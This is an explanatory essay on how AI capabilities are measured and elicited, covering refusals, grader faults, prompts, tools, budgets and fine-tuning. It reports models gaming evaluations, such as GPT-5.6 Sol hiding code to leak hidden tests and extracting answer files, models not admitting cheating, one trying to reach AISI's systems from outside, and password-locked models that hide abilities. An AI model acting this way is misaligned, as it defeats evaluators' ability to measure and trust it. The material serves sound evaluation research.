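Adding irrelevant information should also make no difference. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserts red herrings into graduate economics problems without changing the correct answers. Comparing a model's answers to the same problem with and without the red herring separates the red herring's effect from the problem's difficulty and the model's general strength.

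Harding and Sharadin add that the changes should be ones the model could encounter in the setting the claim is about. If a model will only receive questions in English, its English answers can still count as attempts even if it fails on a Finnish translation.

### Counting only the attempts

The test for attempts is part of a five-step protocol that Harding and Sharadin propose for deciding whether a model can do something:

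1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every question to the model.
4. Discard the outputs that are not attempts, using a test chosen in advance.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it makes an attempt. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the ability.

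Choosing the test in advance matters because a tester who chose it afterwards could dismiss every wrong answer as a non-attempt, and any model would then score 100%. When the result is negative, a tester also can't know everything stated in step 5, because nobody can try every set of conditions.

Suppose a model gets 200 addition questions. It refuses 80 and attempts 120, of which it gets 114 right. Its raw score is 114/200, or 57%, and its success rate per attempt is 114/120, or 95%. As with the phishing emails, the 57% predicts what users will see, and the 95% is closer to what the model can do. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate per attempt is about 89% to 98%. The six wrong answers are also worth reading, because the grader may have marked a correct answer wrong over formatting, such as 1,057 instead of 1057.

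The refusals create more uncertainty than the sample size does. The model's success rate over the full set could be anywhere from 57%, if it would have got all 80 refused sums wrong, to 97%, if it would have got them all right. The 95% applies to the whole set only if the refused sums resemble the attempted ones, which a tester can check by comparing the two groups. If the model refused every sum with numbers longer than six digits, for example, the 95% applies only to sums with shorter numbers.

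Now suppose the model attempts only five of the 200 questions and gets all five right. Its success rate per attempt is 100%, but a model that succeeds 55% of the time would get five in a row right about one time in 20. Its success rate over the full set could be anything from 2.5% to 100%. The five questions might all be sums like 20 + 30, whose answers the model could easily have memorised. The test for attempts also misclassifies some outputs, and with so few attempts, one or two errors could change the result.

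### What behaviour cannot settle

No behavioural test can separate two abilities that would lead to the same outputs under all conditions. Some philosophers want to know whether a model understands language or is only sensitive to which words tend to occur together. If the two never led to different answers, we couldn't tell which was true by asking the model questions. For practical purposes, this often doesn't matter. Harding and Sharadin think it would be fair to say that the man sorting Ming vases can detect forgeries if his rule of thumb worked on every vase. BERT's rules were different because researchers found sentences on which they failed.

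The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the wording changes the correct answer, so testers cannot change the wording alone. With memorised material, it is unclear how much rewording is enough, because a problem with new names and numbers may still be close enough to the original for a memorised method to work. A model that deliberately added one to every sum would also be a difficult case, because its answers would change with the task, making it appear to be trying and failing. In such cases, testers may need to examine the model's internal workings.

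### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats, testers have to decide whether its success counts. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026. On METR's software tasks, cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

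METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. It knows roughly how long a person needs for each task, and it looks for the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, it does so by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rates. Such a curve can take the form

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.5, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty, and the model itself may finish a four-hour task much faster or slower than a person would.

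METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules, each of which answers a different question about ability:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | The length of task the model completes by permitted means, given how often it cheats |
| Discard them | 71 hours | The length of task the model completes when it keeps to the rules |
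| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | The length of task on which the model can get a passing score by any means |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. The result is useful to a buyer who needs the work done properly, but it mixes ability with propensity, like the 57% in the addition example, because the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. Even under this rule, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

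Discarding the cheating runs follows Harding and Sharadin's protocol if cheating doesn't count as attempting the task as set. It has the same weakness as discarding the 80 refusals. It left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative about this model. The interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours, the latter being more than five years of full-time work.

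Counting cheating as success is harder to defend as a measure of software engineering. Finding a way round the rules takes skill, and a safety evaluator may well want to measure it. But human working time is a poor scale for that skill, because extracting a hidden answer may be no harder on a task that takes a person a day than on one that takes an hour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test.

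A simple example shows why the scoring rule makes so much difference. Suppose a model solves three of ten equally long tasks, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Rearranging the formula gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. With β at 0.5, raising p from 30% to 70% multiplies the horizon by about 30.

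METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on detecting cheating, because any run in which METR missed it would count as a success. The 11.3-hour figure could therefore be too high as well as too low. The figure of over 270 hours does not depend on detection, but it is well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

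Estimates can be uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because software scores them automatically and they rarely include penalties for mistakes or involve other agents. Even a precise horizon would therefore reveal little about how a model handles messier work.

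METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but the trend is only indirect evidence about one model, and the scores came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

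### Detecting cheating

Cheating occurs across multiple models and tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a study in which models had to find hidden strings of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. A language model monitor read the record of each run and flagged actions that were outside the rules. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it flagged attempts to cheat in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% by GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published results.

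When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. A tester who relied on their answers or their reasoning would have accepted many false successes.

One of AISI's tasks was misconfigured, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Evaluators could use tasks like this as a check, since any success on a task with no legitimate solution must be false.

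OpenAI noticed contamination in a similar way. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" setting that the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. A competent programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed.

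### Failures caused by the grader

OpenAI judged those tasks nearly impossible because it had examined the tests as well as the models. It audited the 138 problems, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these problems.

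In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a program recognise Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults. Models often fixed the described fault but still failed. Another 5.1% of the problems had various other flaws.

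OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slow progress may have been due to the limit of the test rather than the limit of the models' programming ability. But checking only the failures makes a model look better than it is, because the successes may contain errors too.

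OpenAI later examined both in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

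The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70% on the sound ones, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may be incomplete repairs that passed a weak one. Both count the same toward the score, so telling them apart requires reading the code.

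## Changing the prompt, the tools and the computing budget

A tester may have checked every failed run, found no fault in the grader and confirmed that the model attempted the tasks, but the failures still come from one prompt, one set of tools and one computing budget. To learn whether the model or these conditions caused the failures, the tester has to vary the conditions. Varying them is the main part of elicitation, and it is easy to do badly. A tester who stops after two prompts may miss what a strong model can do, while rewriting the prompt until the score looks good can make a weak model look strong.

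### The steps of the search

Several organisations have published protocols for this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for the institute's own researchers. METR (2024) wrote guidelines for testing agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers advice to outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. None of them gives the whole procedure as a single list, but together they support this order:

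1. Fix the task, the scoring rule and a baseline result. Divide the tasks into a development set, for trying things out, and a held-out test set.
2. Write down the rule for stopping.
3. Vary the wording of the prompt and add worked examples.
4. Let the model reason before it answers.
5. Add tools and memory.
6. Raise the computing budget in stages.
7. Choose the best combination by its results on the development set.
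8. Run that combination on the test set, and report the result along with everything that was tried.

Testers settle the scoring first because changing it later would make the results impossible to interpret. If a tester rewrites the prompt and also starts accepting looser answer formats, a rise from 40% to 55% could come from either change. The network advises scoring every model's outputs in the same way, but standardising the prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires.

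The AI Security Institute also advises a short pilot study, which can reveal a broken tool before it ruins many runs. Its researchers report both failed and successful ideas so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

### Wording, worked examples and reasoning

If only attempts can count as successes, a model's success rate has two parts:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

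Worked examples mainly raise the first part, and step-by-step reasoning mainly raises the second. Here is how this might look for a model that often comments on a puzzle instead of solving it:

| Prompt | Attempts | Success per attempt | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| With worked examples | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 80% | 48% |
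| With both | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The worked examples and the reasoning produce almost the same overall score for different reasons, which a tester can see only by counting how many questions the model attempts. The count also helps the tester decide what to try next. More examples of the format would do little for a model that already attempts 98% of the questions. In practice the two effects are harder to separate, because an example can demonstrate a method as well as a format.

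*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) explains why written reasoning helps. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. According to theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, models of the usual design cannot solve many multi-step problems if they have to answer immediately. Each token of written reasoning gives the model another round of computation and an earlier result to build on.

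A 2025 experiment by Geiping and colleagues used a model that can do extra computation without writing more, by repeating its internal processing before it produces a token. In one test item, somebody is making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model preferred "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights and the question didn't change, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't work out the sentence.

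### Tools, memory and budget

A tool can do part of the work for the model. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word can write a two-line program to count them. The model's memory is limited because it can take in only so much text at once, so in a long task the scaffold has to keep some of the record, summarise some and drop the rest. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the scaffold to an automatic prompt engineer because it writes a new prompt at every step. A careless summary at one step can therefore ruin the next, just as a badly worded question can.

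In an early experiment, METR (2024) measured the effect of such changes on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then gave the June version better tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simple one with the same model, so adding software can also hide an ability.

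METR tentatively concluded, from one set of tasks and a few techniques, that it is not easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence, but it is a poor guide to current models, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show. Other early work found larger effects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that some improvements made after the main training raised performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost. These figures describe the techniques that worked best, so they don't predict what any one technique will add to a particular model.

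METR allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off. This plateau is good evidence that the same agent would gain little from a larger budget. It is much weaker evidence about the model's limits, because the same model in an agent with better memory might have made use of the extra tokens. METR did not tell the agents about the limit, so it could calculate afterwards how they would have scored with smaller budgets. Agents that knew their limit might have planned differently.

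A larger budget can also lower a score. Fable 5.1 made more unrequested edits at high effort, and METR's guidelines mention agents that check every step so carefully that they run out of tokens. Testing several budgets is therefore better than testing only the largest.

### Auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that lowers performance without being part of the competence under test. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. They regard this as a form of anthropocentric bias, because psychologists routinely consider such factors when people fail. For example, a student may know the material but fail an exam because of nerves. They argue that researchers who study language models are quick to question whether a success was genuine but rarely question whether a failure was.

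One auxiliary factor is an extra demand that the test makes, such as requiring a model to discuss a sentence when the tester only wants to know whether the model follows the grammar. Another is a limit on computation, as with the glow sticks. Changing the prompt may remove the extra demand, and a larger computing budget may remove the limit.

These changes may not help when one process inside the network disrupts another, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. Their example comes from small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2. A network developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to interfere with its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. A tester who saw only the wrong answers could not have known that the network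 had the method. Millière and Rathkopf therefore recommend examining the network's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

It is difficult to tell whether a given demand is auxiliary to the ability being tested. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, and that the models counted badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

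Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it comes from other parts, the demand is auxiliary for that system, even if people find it trivial. This test seems right, but it is hard to apply without knowing how the system works. A practical substitute is to give the model a counting tool. If it then solves the scrambled puzzles, counting was the obstacle. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion becomes more plausible. A sceptic could still insist that anyone who understands the analogy should be able to apply it to a new alphabet unaided. The two sides would then be using "reasoning by analogy" to mean different abilities.

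Millière and Rathkopf describe another form of anthropocentric bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from ours. A network that adds by an unfamiliar procedure can still add if the procedure is general, unlike one that looks up memorised sums and would fail on new ones. They argue that a model's method need not match human thought, even if human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They do consider it a sensible place to begin looking.

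### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gave an early demonstration of an extra demand by comparing models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities they assign to words. One example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". To check whether a model has learned that the verb should agree with "keys", a tester can read off the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer the question correctly, the model has to understand it and report on its own predictions, as well as having learned the grammar.

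Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, covering word prediction, grammar and whether a sentence made sense. For instance, a model should treat an archer as more likely to release an arrow than an interview. Reading the model's probabilities directly generally gave results as good as or better than asking it questions. The answers tended to agree less with the probabilities as the questions became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

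The models were small or early, up to GPT-3.5, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in today's models. Millière and Rathkopf report that Hu and Frank found a similar pattern in 2024 across a range of model sizes. However, many companies no longer let outsiders see the probabilities. OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

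The probabilities a model assigns to sentences are an imperfect measure of its competence. A model may give one sentence a higher probability because its words are more common, which is why Hu and Levy compared pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. Probabilities are also of limited use to a teacher who wants an assistant to explain grammar, because the assistant has to put its knowledge into words.

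### A matched comparison with people

Unequal instructions can distort a comparison between models and people in the same way. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Here "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. People did better than the models on the hard cases.

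Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts to give them a comparable introduction, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The people had also practised, so the objection that the examples taught the models the grammar instead of showing them the task would undermine the original comparison as much as Lampinen's. His result removes the evidence that the models were worse at nested grammar, but it doesn't show that they process it as people do. People might also have done better with a pencil and paper.

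### Choosing on some tasks and reporting on others

The more prompts a tester tries, the more likely it is that one will do well by luck. Suppose 40 prompts each lead to success on half of all tasks, and the tester tries each one on 100 development tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and if the results are independent, the best of the 40 will score about 61% on average. On new tasks, that prompt will score about 50%. The final figure therefore has to come from tasks that weren't used to choose the prompt. METR includes a development score far above the test score among its warning signs.

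METR's guidelines treat failures differently according to how easily someone could fix them:

| Failure | Example | During development | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and run again, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it | Count it as a failure |
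| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without tailoring the agent to these tasks, or decide to repair such failures by hand | Count it as a failure, unless the tester decided earlier to repair it |

METR classes refusals as spurious failures, because a little further training would probably remove them. Counting a refusal as a success is a cautious choice for a safety evaluator, but it assumes that the model would have succeeded. In the earlier example of the 200 sums, an evaluator who did this would report 97% as the true rate, when it is only the highest rate the results allow.

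Under the same guidelines, the tester continues until no spurious failures remain on the development tasks and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. A simpler rule would be to stop after three consecutive rounds that each add less than two points. Either rule can end the search too early, but setting it beforehand prevents a developer who hopes for a low score on a dangerous task from stopping at a convenient moment.

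*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it. Testers can't register every prompt, because they write many in response to earlier failures. But they can register the stopping rule and then record each change, the reason for it and its effect, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

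METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a complete evaluation by its own guidelines or confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expected. It warned in its collection of evaluation resources that the result will be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure, and too high if the tester wrongly classes real failures as spurious. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.

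### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for the model from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text the model has in front of it as it works.

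If "the model" means the weights, both scores are evidence about the same thing, and the higher one is closer to the limit of its ability. The Standard harness then kept Astra from showing part of what it could do, as working without paper would for a mathematician. If "the model" means what a customer gets, the relevant score depends on whether the customer also gets OpenAI's context features. Astra scored 99.9% with those features, and someone who runs it in a plain harness should expect something closer to 62.7%.

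The harness could not have scored anything without a model, so The Next Web's headline, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", goes too far (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). But it is fair to ask how much the harness contributed. Astra deserves the credit for solving the environments if the harness only preserved what Astra had seen and done, but the engineers deserve some of it if the harness contained strategies suited to these particular environments.

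Running an older OpenAI model in both harnesses could show how much of Astra's score depends on the adapter. Suppose the older model scored 20% in the Standard harness and 25% in the Provider Adapter. The adapter would then be of little use without a strong model, and Astra's 99.9% would reflect an ability that the older model lacks. If the older model's score instead rose from 20% to 95%, the high scores would be mostly due to the adapter, and we would learn little about Astra in particular from its 99.9%.

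The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. In July, it reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's score would mix differences between the models with differences between the harnesses.

### Two Erdős problems or five

The other case concerns budget. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, includes a set named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems in that set within a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts.

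The two problems show what somebody could expect from Astra for a known amount of computation, while the five are those it has solved at least once, under whatever conditions people tried. A model that solves a problem in only 3% of its attempts could easily fail to solve it within a fixed budget but succeed if people kept trying.

One correct solution is strong evidence that Astra can solve a particular problem, however many failures came before it, because mathematicians can check a proof and nobody produces one by guessing. The main doubt would be whether the model had seen a solution in its training data. The five are almost useless as evidence that Astra is better than another model at such problems, unless the other model had as many attempts. They also depended partly on the people who decided to continue and picked out the correct solutions. A mathematician with a small budget should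 therefore base plans on the two, while one with a large budget and a reliable way of checking proofs could hope for more.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions

The obvious way to compare two models is to give them the same prompt, tools and budget. Liang and colleagues used the same prompts for every model in HELM, a large comparison published in 2022, because they saw prompts as part of how users behave. Using the same prompts keeps the test cheap and easy to repeat, and it prevents a company from improving its score by outspending its rivals on prompts.

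Testing two models under identical conditions can still favor one of them. Suppose a tester writes a prompt while working with model A, then uses it on both models. Model A scores 70% and model B scores 62%. With the best prompt for each, A scores 75% and B scores 80%. The first comparison shows which model works better with that prompt, and the second is better evidence of which one is more capable. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare species, because a task that suits human hands may be a poor test of a crow's abilities.

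Testing each model under its best conditions can also be unfair, if the testers search harder for one model's best conditions than for the other's. They can avoid this by giving each model the same number of development rounds, the same development tasks and the same stopping rule, even though the models may end up with different prompts and harnesses. The testers must still decide what counts as an equal budget. In METR's experiment, the agents that used a second model to choose between actions consumed about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. Two models with equal token limits may also differ greatly in price and speed.

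A buyer who will use one fixed prompt for every supplier's model needs scores measured under identical conditions, while a scientist interested in ability, or a buyer with engineers to adapt the prompts, needs scores measured under the best conditions for each model. Publishing both scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for Astra, is more useful than publishing only one, provided that readers don't compare one model's best score with another's standard score.

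### When the help contains the answer

If testers may keep improving the conditions, they could eventually paste the whole answer into the prompt. Counting only attempts excludes that extreme case, but partial help is harder to judge. "Check small cases first" could go in the prompt for every mathematics problem, while "use induction on the number of edges" may give away the main idea of one proof. METR's guidelines make roughly the right distinction. They treat a failure as spurious if the model lacks a fact that would be useful across all the tasks, such as today's date or how a tool works, and the tester may then supply that fact, but they treat the failure as real if the model lacks a hint that only one task requires. A tester who writes the prompt before seeing the test tasks, and uses it for all of them, can hardly give away individual answers.

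METR adds that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. This is a useful check on repairs made during a run. Someone who knows no chemistry could remind an agent to save its file, but could not tell it which reagent to use.

Some claims about ability allow for expert help. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation to represent malicious users with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power. To test what a trained chemist could do with a model, the tester may include hints that the chemist would think of. A success would then show what the chemist and the model can do together. A second run without the hints would show how much of it the model can do for someone who knows no chemistry.

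## Training a model to reveal abilities it does not display

If prompts and tools fail to reveal an ability, a tester can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task, which changes its weights slightly, and then test it again. Suppose Claire, the Londoner who never speaks French, speaks it fluently after an afternoon with a phrase book. She must have known it already, because nobody learns a language in an afternoon. If she had needed six years of lessons, her family could infer little from her fluency about what she knew before. Success after fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way, because fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has or give it a new one.

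### A definition from 2021

In *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)* (2021), Barnes asked researchers to look for cases in which language models do worse for their users than they could. Finding them requires knowing what a model could have done. Barnes took her definition of "capable" from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper she co-wrote on the programming model Codex.

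On this definition, a model's capabilities include latent ones. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, or altering its internal workings. The technique must draw on capabilities latent in the model and not add new ones.

That condition is necessary, but it makes the definition hard to use. To find out whether fine-tuning revealed an ability, a tester must already know that it didn't add one. The amount of fine-tuning data doesn't show which happened either. Ten billion tokens is only 0.1% of an original training set of ten trillion, but it is as much text as tens of thousands of textbooks, and a model could learn a great deal from it.

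The definition also allows an indirect argument. If a model can do task Y, and we know that Y requires X, then the model is capable of X. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers can presumably add single digits. But an observer who sees only the answers can't be sure that the model's method for Y includes X. Even if it does, the model may be unable to output the result of X separately, just as people use knowledge they can't put into words.

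The Codex paper applied the definition to faulty code. The researchers showed Codex three solved programming problems before each new one, with solutions that were either correct or subtly buggy. They also tested an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. Codex still wrote faulty code more often after the buggy examples. Its better results after correct examples are direct evidence that it could have done better after the buggy ones.

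The researchers also wanted to show that Codex was misaligned, which required it to be able to tell when a user wants correct code. They assumed that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction. This may well be true, but a guess about what fine-tuning would reveal is much weaker evidence than the result of fine-tuning.

### Revealing and teaching

Barnes suggests that if a change to the prompt improves a model's results but would not help a person do the task, the change probably hasn't supplied missing knowledge. The same test works for training examples. One solved programming problem would not teach a beginner to program, so if training on one turns a model that programs poorly into one that programs well, the model probably already had the ability.

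Another sign that training has revealed an ability is that the model improves on tasks the examples didn't cover. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a small model on fewer than 200 million tokens of short Python exercises that used only basic libraries (collections of ready-made code). The resulting model, phi-1, was also much better at complicated algorithms and at using other libraries. The paper suggests that the exercises helped the model reorganise and consolidate what it had learned earlier. This is convincing for the other libraries, because exercises that never use a library can hardly teach its commands. It is less convincing for the algorithms, because so many exercises could have taught general programming skills that carry over to harder problems.

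Testers can use a comparison model to help determine whether training revealed an ability or taught it. They use the same examples to train a model of similar size that clearly lacks the ability. If that model also succeeds afterwards, the examples are enough to teach the task, and the first model's success is no longer good evidence of what it could do before training.

Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the matter as one of degree, and measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing that fine-tuning needs. This measure is useful to a developer about to publish a model's weights, but it doesn't distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one. A model may need only a handful of examples to learn something new and simple, such as ending every answer with a particular word, but far more to reveal an old ability that someone has hidden well. Success with little computing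 is good evidence that the model already had the ability only when the task is too complex to learn with so little.

### Models locked with a password

Testers rarely know what hidden abilities a model has, so it is hard for them to check whether fine-tuning finds them. There are a few natural examples, such as the 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own examples by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

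They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak model when it didn't. The training data combined two sets of pairs:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)},

where x is a problem. For programming, the strong answers came from a model with seven billion weights that the researchers had fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions, and the weak ones came from Pythia-1B, which has one billion. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the prompts with weak answers, the researchers inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would respond only to the right one.

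Greenblatt and colleagues hold that a model has an ability if it shows that ability under some reasonable prompt. A request to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary isn't, because it supplies the ability. The password counts as a reasonable prompt, so the locked models certainly had the abilities. This definition is narrower than the Codex paper's because it excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. Under this definition, fine-tuning is a way to find abilities that the right prompt would also have revealed.

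The researchers tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them on correct answers, without using the password. They scored each model by the share of new problems it answered correctly:

| Task | Number of problems | Source of the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | One demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | One demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance |
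| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations | A few demonstrations helped greatly, but the score never reached the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions from MMLU | 15,439 | Correct answers | A few hundred demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance |

On the tasks other than MMLU, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. This is strong evidence that the training revealed an ability, because one solved problem can't contain the methods for thousands of others. As a rough comparison, Pythia-1B was still much worse than the strong model after training on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, or more than 380 for programming. But Pythia-1B is also smaller, so it may learn less from each example.

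The MMLU result shows that the amount of training needed to reveal an ability is an imperfect measure of how well it is hidden. The locked models needed hundreds of examples, but their knowledge wasn't necessarily better hidden. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas a worked solution is a long text that gives the model much more to learn from and is harder to memorise. Comparisons between tasks should therefore consider how much each example contains as well as how many are needed.

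### How the demonstrations affect the result

Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many the researchers used. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often fell far short of what they could do with the password. A locked model probably can't copy all of a weaker model's mistakes, but it copies enough of them that part of its ability stays hidden.

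Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities partly by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 could do better than that earlier version, the demonstrations may have kept its score down.

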